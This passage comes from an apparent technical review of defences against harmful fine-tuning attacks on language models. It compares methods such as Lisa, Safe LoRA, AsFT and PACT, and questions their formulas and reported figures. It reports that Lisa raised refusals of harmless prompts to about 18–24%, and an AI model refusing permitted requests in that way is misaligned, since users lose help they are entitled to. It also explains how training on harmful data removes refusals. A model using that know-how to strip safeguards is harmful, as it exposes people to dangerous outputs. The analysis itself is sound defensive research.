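The squared distance is the proximal term, and $\rho$ has the same role as $\lambda$. Huang and colleagues added it because alternation alone failed when they gave safety few steps. With 500 steps each for safety and the task, the harmful score was 46.0%. With 100 safety steps and 900 task steps, it was 48.4%, not far below the 51.6% of ordinary fine-tuning. The weights also moved further between switches, which the researchers thought caused the failure.

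The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B on film reviews with 10% harmful data, with a moderation model as the judge.

| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| Safety examples mixed into the task data | 43.9% | 95.2% |
| Alternation without the proximal term | 49.0% | 95.2% |
| Proximal term without safety data | 32.3% | 87.3% |
| Lisa | 40.2% | 94.8% |

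Safety training alone gave a harmful score of about 34%, so Lisa prevented roughly two-thirds of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy. The proximal term on its own gave the lowest harmful score, though. According to Huang and colleagues, that version ties the model to its initial weights. Lisa's reference changes at every switch, so the model can still move far from its initial weights through many small shifts, which probably explains both its better accuracy and its weaker protection.

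On film reviews, an easy task, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 40.9% to 36.3% and the accuracy by only half a percentage point. On school mathematics, which is harder, Lisa cut Llama-2's harmful score from 52.3% to 36.8%, but its accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9%. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 24.3% to 28.0%.

Huang and colleagues also prove that if $\rho$ is larger than a constant describing how quickly the gradients can change, Lisa converges to a point where the safety and task gradients cancel. The theorem doesn't cover how often the model would refuse harmful requests at that point.

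These experiments provide little evidence about whether Lisa prevents damage from harmless data, because there was hardly any damage to prevent. When the film reviews contained no harmful examples, the score was 34.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 34.9% with Lisa. The safety examples and the harmful examples also came from the same collection, BeaverTails, which may have improved Lisa's results.

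Alssum and colleagues removed that overlap by taking the safety examples from a different collection and measuring ASR on three other sets of requests. Lisa did better in their test. With 10% harmful data, it cut Llama-2's ASR from 76.7% to 1.8% on mathematics and from 86.9% to 1.2% on programming. Reducing the safety set from 250 examples to 50 raised the mathematics figure only to 3.1%.

But Lisa also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate was 18.0% after the mathematics run and 23.5% after the programming run, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues think the extra safety data caused these refusals. Accuracy on mathematics and programming also fell by 2 to 3 points, and in Gemma-2B the mathematics score dropped from 30.4% to 21.0%.

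Lisa takes modestly more time and memory than ordinary fine-tuning. In Huang and colleagues' measurements, 1,000 steps took 8.3% longer and used 51.1 GB of memory instead of 48.0 GB. A tenth of Lisa's steps train on safety data, so matching the number of task steps in ordinary fine-tuning would take about 20% longer overall.

### AlignGuard-LoRA: a Fisher penalty on directions

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, use Fisher information to choose directions instead of single weights, which avoids EWC's trouble with combinations. For each layer they compute a Fisher matrix $F$, take the eigenvectors that account for about 80% of its total, and build the projection $P$ onto them. They then split the LoRA update into two parts:

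$$\Delta W_A = P\,\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W_T = (I-P)\,\Delta W.$$

The first part is supposed to contain the changes that affect alignment, and the second the changes that serve the task. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A\|F^{1/2}\Delta W_A\|^2 + \lambda_T\|H^{1/2}\Delta W_T\|^2 + \text{overlap penalties}.$$

The $\lambda_A$ term penalizes movement in each direction in proportion to that direction's sensitivity. The $\lambda_T$ term penalizes everything else more mildly. Its $H$ can be the identity matrix, which gives a plain L2 penalty.

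One of the two overlap penalties, the squared cosine of the angle between $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_T$, is always zero and so has no effect. A projection satisfies $P(I-P) = P - P^2 = 0$, which makes the two parts perpendicular. Das and colleagues note that the parts are perpendicular, yet report that removing this penalty increased the loss of alignment by 11.4%. Either their code differs from their formulas, or the reported increase is noise.

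A more serious doubt is which gradients the Fisher matrix is computed from. In the main description, they are gradients of the task loss, and a later passage confirms that the matrix doesn't use gradients from alignment data alone. But an appendix describes gradients on "alignment-sensitive tokens". If the matrix is computed from the task loss, the method protects the directions that matter most to the new task, which is close to holding $x$ instead of $y$ in the two-weight example.

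For the same reason, it is unclear whether AlignGuard-LoRA needs safety data. Das and colleagues say that training uses no alignment supervision, but they chose the penalty strengths using DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts. The main safety result comes from the same set.

In that result, the aligned model refused 91.3% of unsafe prompts. It refused 71.4% after ordinary LoRA training on summarisation and 92.3% after training with AlignGuard-LoRA. The paper calls this a 50% reduction in drift, but by these figures the method prevented all of the drift. The experiments cover only one model, described as Llama 3 with 7 billion weights, a size that Meta never released. These problems make the paper weak evidence for the method, although a Fisher penalty on directions is a reasonable idea.

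Das and colleagues report a loss of task performance of less than 1% and an increase in training time of less than 15%. Once the directions are known, storing them should take little space, because 32 directions for a layer 4,096 wide are only 131,072 numbers.

### Gentler training settings

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the safety damage from fine-tuning on harmless data comes from poor training settings, and that a developer can avoid it without any safety data. They suggest that small batches and high learning rates can easily pull a model out of its safety basin.

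The researchers varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches whose gradients they added up before each step. Adding up gradients has almost the same effect as using a larger batch. On Dolly's roughly 14,400 examples, an epoch takes 900 steps with a batch size of 16 but only 56 with a batch size of 256. They trained the gentler runs for more epochs to make sure the models still learned something.

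With a learning rate of 0.00005, the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat stayed high regardless of how long training lasted. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and longer training, the ASR fell from 15.56% to 8.56%. Larger batches and more gradient accumulation also lowered it. The best combination of settings gave an ASR of 4.62% on Dolly, with a slightly better MT-Bench score than the default settings.

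The paper's summary gives this as a fall from 16% to about 5%, but the final rates were higher in other cases. With the best settings, the attack success rate on Alpaca was still 8.08%. For two other models fine-tuned on Dolly, the rate after tuning fell from 63.5% to 13.3% (Qwen2.5-3B) and from 49.0% to 18.3% (Phi-3).

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* supports the finding on learning rates. Harm rose consistently as the learning rate increased above 0.00005, until it reached a plateau. But smaller batches weren't always worse. In the paper's fine-tuning runs on 100 selected Dolly examples, harm peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20.

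It is hard to judge from Kim and colleagues' experiments how much gentle settings reduce task performance. MT-Bench tests general conversation, which the model could already do, so a model could score well while learning little from the new data. On the narrower tasks in *DataRx*, the lower learning rate usually gave lower accuracy. Gentle settings also take more time, because they require extra epochs and trial runs to find the right values. They need no extra memory unless the batch is larger.

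### Averaging the weights

To avoid the search for settings, Kim and colleagues propose keeping a moving average of the weights during fine-tuning:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

The average starts at the aligned model's weights, and a larger $\eta$ gives earlier weights more influence. The table compares averaging with the paper's other methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Rehearsal mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, and A-GEM removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples.

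| Method | Safety data? | Dolly: ASR | MT-Bench | Alpaca: ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| L2 penalty | No | 14.42% | 3.81 | 18.46% | 4.13 |
| Best settings | No | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Rehearsal | Yes | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.58% | 3.81 | 2.31% | 4.16 |
| Moving average | No | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |

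Averaging gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of any method that didn't use safety data, and it also reduced the rate to 3.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.5% for Phi-3. It helped less on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, where the rate fell from 57.5% to 37.3% for Llama-2 and from 83.1% to 70.6% for Qwen. The method adds little computation, but the developer has to store a second copy of the weights being trained, about 14 GB for 7 billion weights at two bytes each.

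These results are hard to explain with the printed formula. $\eta$ is 0.1 in the set-up, but the 2.70% is reported for 0.25 in the comparison of different values. Even at 0.25, the aligned model's share of the average falls below a thousandth after five steps, so the average is almost the same as the latest weights. If training continued from the average instead, plain gradient descent would only take steps that were a quarter shorter.

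A different procedure would fit the results better. Kim and colleagues also describe their method as merging with the original model during updates. If each step moved the weights a fraction $\eta$ of the way back to the aligned model, this pull would cancel each training step once the model was $(1-\eta)/\eta$ steps from its start. That distance is 99 steps for $\eta = 0.01$, 3 steps for 0.25 and 1.5 steps for 0.4. The reported ASRs for those values are 10.19%, 2.70% and 0%, falling as the distance shrinks, as we would expect. This procedure would also explain why averaging only every tenth step gave a much higher ASR, 12.69%.

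On this reading, the moving average is a very strong version of L2-SP. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) treats the lag of averaged weights behind ordinary training as a defect and proposes a way to remove it, but when averaging is used as an anchor, the lag provides the protection. A model that can never get more than three steps from its starting point may have trouble learning an unfamiliar task, and a test of general conversation wouldn't reveal that problem.

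## Restricting the direction of weight changes: Safe LoRA and AsFT

A penalty on every weight limits useful learning as well as harmful learning. Safe LoRA and AsFT try to avoid this by restricting only the direction in which the weights move. Both take their safe direction from the alignment difference. This requires the aligned and base weights, which the developers of many open models publish, but no safety data.

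### Safe LoRA: editing the update after training

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, let the developer fine-tune the model as usual and then edit the result. For each weight matrix that has a LoRA update $\Delta W$, the method takes four steps:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$.
2. Compute $C = VV^{\top}/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the norm of $V$.
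3. Multiply to get $C\,\Delta W$, and measure its cosine similarity to $\Delta W$.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise leave the update alone.

Hsu and colleagues treat a low similarity as a sign that the update has moved away from the alignment direction, and they suspect that this is why fine-tuning damages safety.

In one experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, using 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. They applied LoRA to two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, producing 64 updates. A threshold of 0.35 selected seven of these for projection. In the table, Rouge-1 measures word overlap between the model's summary and a reference summary, and GPT-4 graded harmfulness from 1 to 5.

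| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Rouge-1 | Harmfulness | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.0% | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 50.7% | 2.63 | 45.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 1.30 | 8.8% |

Editing seven updates removed most of the harm while keeping almost all of the new skill. (The paper also reports that harmfulness fell by more than 2, which is impossible because it started at 2.63 on a scale with a minimum of 1.) In Llama-3-8B, the researchers had to project about 35% of the updates to cut the ASR from 20.6% to 10.3%. Gemma's ASR fell from 93.3% to 32.4%, and its Rouge-1 score fell from 50.0% to 46.5%.

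Llama-2 had an ASR of 86.7% after fine-tuning on the roughly 50,000 harmless examples in Alpaca. Safe LoRA lowered this to 6.7%, while mixing ten safe examples into the training data instead lowered it only to 80%. When the model was fine-tuned on 100 purely harmful examples, adding the same ten safe examples worked about as well as Safe LoRA.

Developers have no obvious way to choose how many updates to project. Hsu and colleagues projected seven when 10% of the data was harmful, 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%, but a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' files doesn't know the harmful share in advance.

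### What the projection does to an update

$C$ is a shortcut for a true projection, which would be

$$\hat C = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}.$$

Computing $\hat C$ took Hsu and colleagues 2.17 seconds, compared with 0.0086 seconds for $C$. If those are the times for one matrix, the exact version would take less than two and a half minutes for all 64. The developer would have to compute it only once.

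The exact version has a much bigger problem than speed. If $V$ is square and has an inverse, then

$$\hat C = V\,V^{-1}(V^{\top})^{-1}V^{\top} = I,$$

and multiplying by the identity matrix $I$ changes nothing. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues trained in Llama-2 are square, 4096 by 4096, and the difference between two trained matrices of that size almost always has an inverse. Every update would then have a similarity of exactly 1 to its projected version, and Safe LoRA would never edit anything.

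Yet for Llama-2 trained on the 100 harmful examples, the exact version reportedly reduced harmfulness from 4.66 to 1.18, so the matrix the code computed can't have been the identity. Rounding is one possible reason. If the singular values of $V$ range from 1 down to 0.0001, those of $V^{\top}V$ range down to 0.00000001, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic to handle reliably next to 1.

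The shortcut behaves quite differently. Neither paper contains the following calculation. Take

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|V\|_F = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.01} \approx 0.316, \qquad C \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.03 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying a true projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, but this $C$ shrinks both directions, one to 28% and the other to 3%, and a second application would shrink them again. Doubling the size of $V$ also doubles $C$.

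In a real model, $C$ probably shrinks every direction to almost nothing. The factors by which it multiplies its main directions, called eigenvalues, add up to $\|V\|_F$. Suppose alignment moved Llama-2's weights a total distance of 26, about as far as Qwen2.5-7B's, and spread the change evenly across them. Each 4096 by 4096 matrix would then have $\|V\|_F \approx 1.3$, so the average factor would be $1.3/4096$, or about 0.0003. Yang and colleagues' effective rank of about 700 for the alignment difference also limits the largest factor to about 0.011. These figures are rough because the distance comes from another model and the effective rank is an average over many matrices. But even if Llama-2 had moved ten times as far, no direction would keep more than about 11% of its length.

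If that estimate is right, "projecting" an update practically deletes it. The results on the 100 harmful examples fit this well, because there Hsu and colleagues projected all 64 updates:

| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harmfulness | 1.058 | 4.66 | 1.055 |
| | MT-Bench | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmfulness | 1.097 | 4.637 | 1.10 |
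| | MT-Bench | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 |

On both measures, each model scored almost the same as it had before fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues call Llama-3's usefulness unsatisfactory, but they present Llama-2 as safe with no loss of usefulness. However, MT-Bench tests only general conversation, so a model with its fine-tuning erased would get the same scores. Llama-3 also lost the MT-Bench gain it had made from fine-tuning.

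They projected every update in this case because the projected and original updates were further apart than for the other datasets. If $C\,\Delta W$ is close to zero, that distance is roughly the length of the update, so the criterion measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights, whatever the direction.

The similarity test is also odd in that the score falls when an update mixes strong and weak directions of $V$, not when it avoids the strong ones. In the two-direction example, an update that lies entirely along the weaker direction has a similarity of 1, because $C$ shortens it without turning it, so Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged. An update that moves three times as far along the weaker direction as along the stronger one has a similarity of 0.6.

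Seven of the 64 updates still accounted for most of the harm, which suggests the much simpler method of deleting those seven. Comparing Safe LoRA with that deletion, and with deleting seven updates at random, would show whether the alignment difference is useful for anything beyond choosing which updates to remove.

### AsFT: a penalty during training

Yang and colleagues, who published AsFT at the AAAI conference in 2026, argue that projecting some layers and not others disrupts what the model has learned across layers. AsFT instead adds a penalty to the training loss from the first step to the last:

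$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|(I - C)\,\Delta W\|^2.$$

The term $C\,\Delta W$ is meant to be the part of the update along the alignment direction, which fine-tuning can change freely. The penalty keeps the rest, $(I-C)\,\Delta W$, small. Yang and colleagues can't penalise the harmful direction directly, because they don't know in advance what harmful data a user might upload. Instead, they use everything outside the alignment direction as a proxy for it, and they justify this by the narrowness of the safety basin.

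They trained with LoRA of rank 8 for ten epochs, with $\lambda = 1$ and 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. For Safe LoRA they projected 40 layers, the number that gave it the best balance of safety and accuracy. The table lists the harmful score, then the task accuracy, for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 48.0%, 94.5% | 11.2%, 89.2% | 6.0%, 93.3% |
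| News topics (AGNEWS) | 17.6%, 84.3% | 5.6%, 81.2% | 4.0%, 84.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.0%, 23.8% | 36.0%, 23.6% | 14.4%, 26.0% |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 20.4%, 49.8% | 5.2%, 54.7% | 3.2%, 58.9% |
| Average | 35.50%, 63.10% | 14.50%, 62.19% | 6.90%, 65.63% |

AsFT had the lowest average harmful score of the methods tested. Lisa, which also uses safety data, came second with 10.8%. Some individual gaps are small. Most harmful scores in the paper are multiples of 0.4, which suggests that the test had 250 requests. If so, AsFT's lead over Safe LoRA on news topics is about four answers.

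The higher average accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Nearly all of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning comes from AlpacaEval, where a judge model graded answers to only 70 prompts. The aligned model could already answer these general questions, so a method that keeps the model close to its starting point should do well on them. Safe LoRA also scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on AlpacaEval.

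On news topics, the ranking was the same in all four models:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.6%, 84.3% | 5.6%, 81.2% | 4.0%, 84.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6%, 90.3% | 26.4%, 87.8% | 15.2%, 92.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2%, 90.3% | 8.4%, 85.5% | 5.2%, 87.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0%, 88.3% | 8.4%, 84.7% | 6.0%, 86.6% |
| Average | 43.1%, 88.3% | 12.2%, 84.8% | 7.6%, 87.8% |

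On mathematics, the average across the four models fell from 51.7% to 11.6% with AsFT, and accuracy stayed at about 45%. Mixing in safe examples did slightly better than AsFT on Gemma-2 and equally well on Qwen-2.

Ordinary fine-tuning did less damage to safety when the training data contained nothing harmful. After training on 1,000 mathematics problems, Llama-2 had a harmful score of 8.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.4% with AsFT, but its accuracy was also lower with AsFT, at 23.2% instead of 24.6%. AsFT's protection weakened as the harmful share of the data grew. On news topics, its harmful score was 6.0% with 20% harmful data and 21.6% with 30%, compared with 65.2% for ordinary fine-tuning at 30%.

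AsFT also works with full fine-tuning. Averaged over four proportions of harmful training data, it cut the harmful score on news topics from 21.95% to 4.99% without reducing accuracy. Safe LoRA cut the score to 12.6% and lost about 16 points of accuracy. AsFT made training about 7.5% slower and increased memory use by about the same percentage.

### How strong the penalty should be

Yang and colleagues recommend a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10, a range wide enough that developers would not need to tune it carefully. The table gives the harmful score and accuracy for Llama-2.

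| $\lambda$ | News topics | Film reviews | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6%, 84.3% | 48.0%, 94.5% | 56.0%, 26.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2%, 83.9% | 9.2%, 93.8% | 13.5%, 24.8% |
| 1 | 4.0%, 84.3% | 6.0%, 93.3% | 3.2%, 23.8% |
| 10 | 1.2%, 81.9% | 2.4%, 91.4% | 1.2%, 18.6% |
| 100 | 0.8%, 74.5% | 1.2%, 89.5% | 0.4%, 15.6% |

The range works for the two classification tasks, but on mathematics, $\lambda = 10$ reduces the model's accuracy by more than a quarter. A developer with a difficult task would have to stay near the lower end of the range.

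The mathematics column also differs from the main results. With $\lambda = 1$, the harmful score is 3.2% in this table and 14.4% in the main results. The two accuracies, 23.8% and 26.0%, are swapped, so AsFT raises mathematics accuracy in one table and lowers it in the other. Either at least one table must contain an error or the two must come from different runs.

### Whether AsFT is an L2 penalty

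AsFT's first formula for $C$ is the exact projection, but Yang and colleagues say in the first version of the paper that they use Safe LoRA's shortcut to save time. The choice matters because, with the exact projection and a square, invertible $V$, $I - C$ is zero, so the penalty vanishes and AsFT becomes ordinary fine-tuning.

With the shortcut and the same $V$ as before, with 0.3 and 0.1 on its diagonal,

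$$I - C \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.97 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The penalty squares these factors, so movement along the two directions is penalized 51% and 94% as much as it would be under a plain L2 penalty, $\lambda\|\Delta W\|^2$. Even movement in the direction in which alignment moved the weights most is still penalized substantially. With the rough figures for Llama-2, the factors would all lie between 0.989 and 1, so AsFT's penalty would be within about 2% of plain L2 in every direction.

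The phrase "alignment direction" suggests a third formula, in which $V$ is a single direction in the space of all possible updates to that matrix. That would also amount to an L2 penalty:

| What $C$ is | What the penalty leaves free in a 4096 by 4096 matrix |
|---|---|
| The exact projection, if $V$ has an inverse | Everything |
| A projection onto $V$ as a single direction | One dimension out of 16,777,216 |
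| Safe LoRA's shortcut | Almost nothing |

So none of the three formulas does what the description of AsFT promises, which is to leave a useful set of safe directions free and hold back the rest. (Full fine-tuning also trains matrices with more rows than columns, for which the exact projection does leave some directions out.)

To test whether direction matters, Yang and colleagues penalised $\|C\,\Delta W\|^2$, the part of the weight change along the alignment direction, instead of the part outside it. The harmful score stayed high at every penalty strength they tried, and they conclude that movement along the alignment direction isn't what makes a model unsafe.

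The same result would also be expected if AsFT acts like plain L2, because the reversed penalty is much weaker. In the two-direction example, it has only 8% of the strength of plain L2 in one direction and 0.1% in the other. With the figures for Llama-2, even $\lambda = 100$ would restrain the most affected direction only about as much as plain L2 with $\lambda = 0.01$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, AsFT lowered the harmful score on news topics only from 17.6% to 14.4%. The test therefore compares a strong penalty with an extremely weak one, so it can't separate the effect of direction from the effect of strength.

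It does count as evidence against the exact projection, which would have given the opposite result. AsFT would have had no effect, and the reversed penalty would have been an ordinary L2 penalty at full strength.

Two other results fit the L2 reading. Accuracy keeps falling as $\lambda$ rises, as we would expect if the penalty were pulling the model back to its starting point in every direction. AsFT also tolerates a wider range of learning rates than the defences that rely on safe examples, which fits because the point where a penalty balances the task loss doesn't depend on the learning rate.

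The variant for developers who have no base model uses harmful data to find harmful directions, then steers training away from them. On news topics with 10% harmful data, its harmful score averaged 9.0% over five dataset sizes, compared with 3.2% for AsFT and 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples and 20% harmful data, it reached 26.0%, while AsFT stayed at 6.0%. This gap could mean that AsFT doesn't work by blocking harmful directions, since we might expect a variant that looks for them directly to do at least as well. It could also mean that one harmful dataset doesn't reveal all of them. The paper gives no formula for the variant, which makes the results harder to interpret.

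Plain L2 penalties have had mixed results. Kim and colleagues' penalty barely improved safety, while Lisa's proximal term on its own prevented all the damage but lowered accuracy on film reviews by almost 8 points. AsFT lost only about one point on the same kind of task. Its smaller loss could come from its choice of direction or just from a better choice of penalty strength, and we can't tell which by comparing results across papers.

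Yang and colleagues didn't compare AsFT with an L2 penalty of equal strength. The README in Ramyyang's GitHub repository, which contains the released code, lists settings for five proportions of harmful data and five dataset sizes, but none for plain L2. It describes AsFT's penalty in words but doesn't give the formula for $C$.

### Projections that leave something out

A genuine projection has to use only part of $V$. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, keep the strongest directions of $V$, enough to account for 95% of its squared size. They do this for both the inputs and the outputs of each matrix, which splits a finished LoRA update into four parts. The part inside both sets of directions stays as it is. Each other part $b$ shrinks by the factor

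$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{inside}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}},$$

where $E$ is the squared size of a part. Suppose 5% of an update's squared size is inside both sets, 15% is inside only the input set, 15% only the output set, and 65% neither. Then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 10% of the total. The two mixed parts shrink to 40% of their length and the outside part to 13%.

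The researchers trained two small models on 19,000 instruction examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. CSULoRA cut Llama-3.2-3B's ASR from 60.6% to 1.7%, and its score for following instructions fell from 83.0% to 79.2%, having been 73.6% before fine-tuning. The model therefore kept 60% of what it had learned. Gemma-3-4B's ASR fell from 48.9% to 1.4% with no loss at all. (In the same tests, the researchers ran Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.5, the default in its released code. They also tried 0.35, which selected very few updates and made almost no difference.)

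These results are strong, but they don't establish that the alignment directions explain them. In the worked example, the whole update shrinks to about a third of its length, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues didn't test the effect of just multiplying every update by a third.

Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt Safe LoRA. A harmful update kept more of its effect when projected onto the strongest alignment directions than when projected onto an equal number of random ones. By that measure, a correctly built Safe LoRA would protect a model less well than a projection onto random directions.

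Three training runs could settle most of this for AsFT. The first would set $C$ to zero, which turns the penalty into plain L2, and leave the data, learning rate and $\lambda$ unchanged. If Llama-2's average harmful score stayed near 6.9% and its accuracy near 65.6%, the alignment direction would be contributing nothing. The other two runs would use a true projection for $C$, one onto the strongest few hundred directions of $V$ and the other onto the same number of random directions. The direction matters only if the run with $V$'s directions gives a safer model than the run with random ones at the same accuracy.

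## Holding the model's outputs or internal representations in place

A developer who can't tell which directions in weight space are dangerous can anchor the model's behaviour instead. The penalty then grows only when the model's word probabilities or the internal activations that produce them change, regardless of how the weights move.

### Why distance in weights is a poor guide

As in the earlier toy model of refusal, very different weights can give the same behaviour, and nearly identical weights can give different behaviour.

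In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples while penalizing distance from the aligned weights. After 60 steps, the model was 0.90 from those weights and gave harmful answers to 8% of unseen harmful requests. After 600 steps, it was 0.88 away but gave harmful answers to 73%. Ordinary training on film reviews moved the model a distance of more than 2. As in Chen and colleagues' runs, a distance limit loose enough to allow the harmless training would also have allowed the unsafe model, although a much tighter limit might have excluded it.

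In a second, less convincing experiment, Lu and colleagues trained eight rank-1 LoRA updates, $BA^{\top}$, with the vector $A$ frozen at random values so that training could change only $B$. Every run produced a harmful score above 65%, and the cosine similarities between the updates were below 0.01. The researchers conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in parameter space, so a defence that blocks a few of them will fail.

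Two perpendicular updates can share a harmful component. The moves $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, yet both raise the first coordinate by 1. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, each run could still choose 4,096 numbers freely, so an update of length 1 could move up to about 1/64 along any given direction. If only one direction were harmful, every run could reach the same point along it by moving about 64 times as far. The paper proves that the small cosines follow from the random choice of $A$, so they would appear whether or not the runs shared a harmful direction. Repeating the attack with the best-known harmful direction blocked would show whether the attack depends on it.

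### A penalty on refusal probability

Take a model with a vocabulary of two words, "Sorry" and "Sure". The aligned model answers a certain harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time, and the fine-tuning data contain the same request with the answer "Sure". If $q$ is the new probability of "Sorry", the loss with a KL penalty is

$$-\ln(1-q) + \lambda\left[0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{q} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{1-q}\right].$$

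Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = 0.9\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The penalty above puts the aligned model's probabilities first in the KL divergence. Some methods put the fine-tuned model's first, which gives different results:

| $\lambda$ | Refusal probability, aligned model first | Refusal probability, fine-tuned model first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 45% | 52% |
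| 4 | 72% | 76% |

If the aligned model comes first in the KL divergence, the penalty grows without limit as refusal disappears, but if the fine-tuned model comes first, the penalty never exceeds $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. In that second order, a weak penalty lets refusal disappear almost completely.

Mixing the aligned model's own answers into the fine-tuning data is another form of KL anchor. A model trained on one "Sure" for every $\lambda$ answers sampled from the aligned model would settle at the same $q$ as a model trained with the KL penalty.

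An anchor on outputs or internal representations directly constrains the model only on the prompts where the developer computes it. On a mathematics problem, the aligned model's probability of refusing is already close to zero. A penalty computed there keeps that probability low but does not directly constrain how the model answers a request for malware. Some of the methods below compute their penalty on the fine-tuning data and others on separate prompts, and this choice affects both what they protect and what they prevent the model from learning.

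### Protecting the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argues that alignment mostly changes how answers begin, so its method, *constrained fine-tuning*, anchors the start of each answer most strongly. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful test requests. Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of those requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

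Fine-tuning attacks also mostly change the first few words of an answer. Training the aligned model on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six, and the KL divergence from the aligned model was largest at those first words. Constrained fine-tuning therefore limits how far training can shift their probabilities. It applies this limit to the answers in the fine-tuning data, so it needs no separate safety prompts. This directly hinders the model from learning to open harmful answers with "Sure, here is", but any protection for refusals is indirect when the data are harmless.

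The method has had mixed results in other teams' tests. Lu and colleagues, who call it DeepAlign, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks with 10% harmful data. The method cut the average harmful score on unseen requests from 70.7% to 25.1%, while average task performance fell from 78.1% to 76.0%. It lost accuracy on the film review and news topic tasks, where the whole answer is a short label, so the constraint applies to exactly what the model has to learn.

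In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report worse results for fine-tuning on mathematics with 10% harmful data in the training set. With constrained fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.0% on mathematics, about the same as before training (56.6%) and well below the 81.7% it reached with ordinary fine-tuning. Its attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench was still 80%. Llama-3.1-8B did learn the mathematics under the same constraint, but its ASR was 78.5%.

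### PACT: protecting fifty words

Wang, Shi and colleagues' own method, PACT, protects selected words at every position in the answer. To choose them, the researchers had the aligned Qwen2.5-7B answer harmful prompts and compared its word probabilities with the base model's:

$$d(v) = \text{average of } \big[p_{\text{aligned}}(v) - p_{\text{base}}(v)\big].$$

They kept the 50 words with the largest differences. The top ten include "cannot" and "assistant", but also "I", "can", "or" and a comma. Making all 50 more likely in Qwen2.5-7B cut its ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same with 50 random words barely changed it. Forbidding the 50 words raised ASR only to 41.5%. These words can trigger a refusal, but most of the refusals did not depend on them.

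During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty restricted to these words, with more weight on those with a larger $d(v)$. As printed, the formula compares two distributions over the 50 words alone, so it doesn't penalize a fall in their total probability. Suppose the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.6, "cannot" 0.3 and "Sure" 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91. The probabilities of the two safety words are still in the ratio two to one, so the penalty doesn't change even though the model is now much less likely to refuse. In the experiments, the raw scores of the safety words fell much less with PACT than with ordinary fine-tuning. Either the code also accounts for total probability, or harmful training changes the relative probabilities of the 50 words enough to trigger the penalty.

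PACT computes the penalty on the answers in the fine-tuning data, including any harmful ones. This creates a problem with the reference, because an aligned model that has just read half of a harmful answer is itself less inclined to refuse. The researchers therefore mix in a second reference, the aligned model's word scores when it sees the answer so far but not the request. The weight on this second reference is

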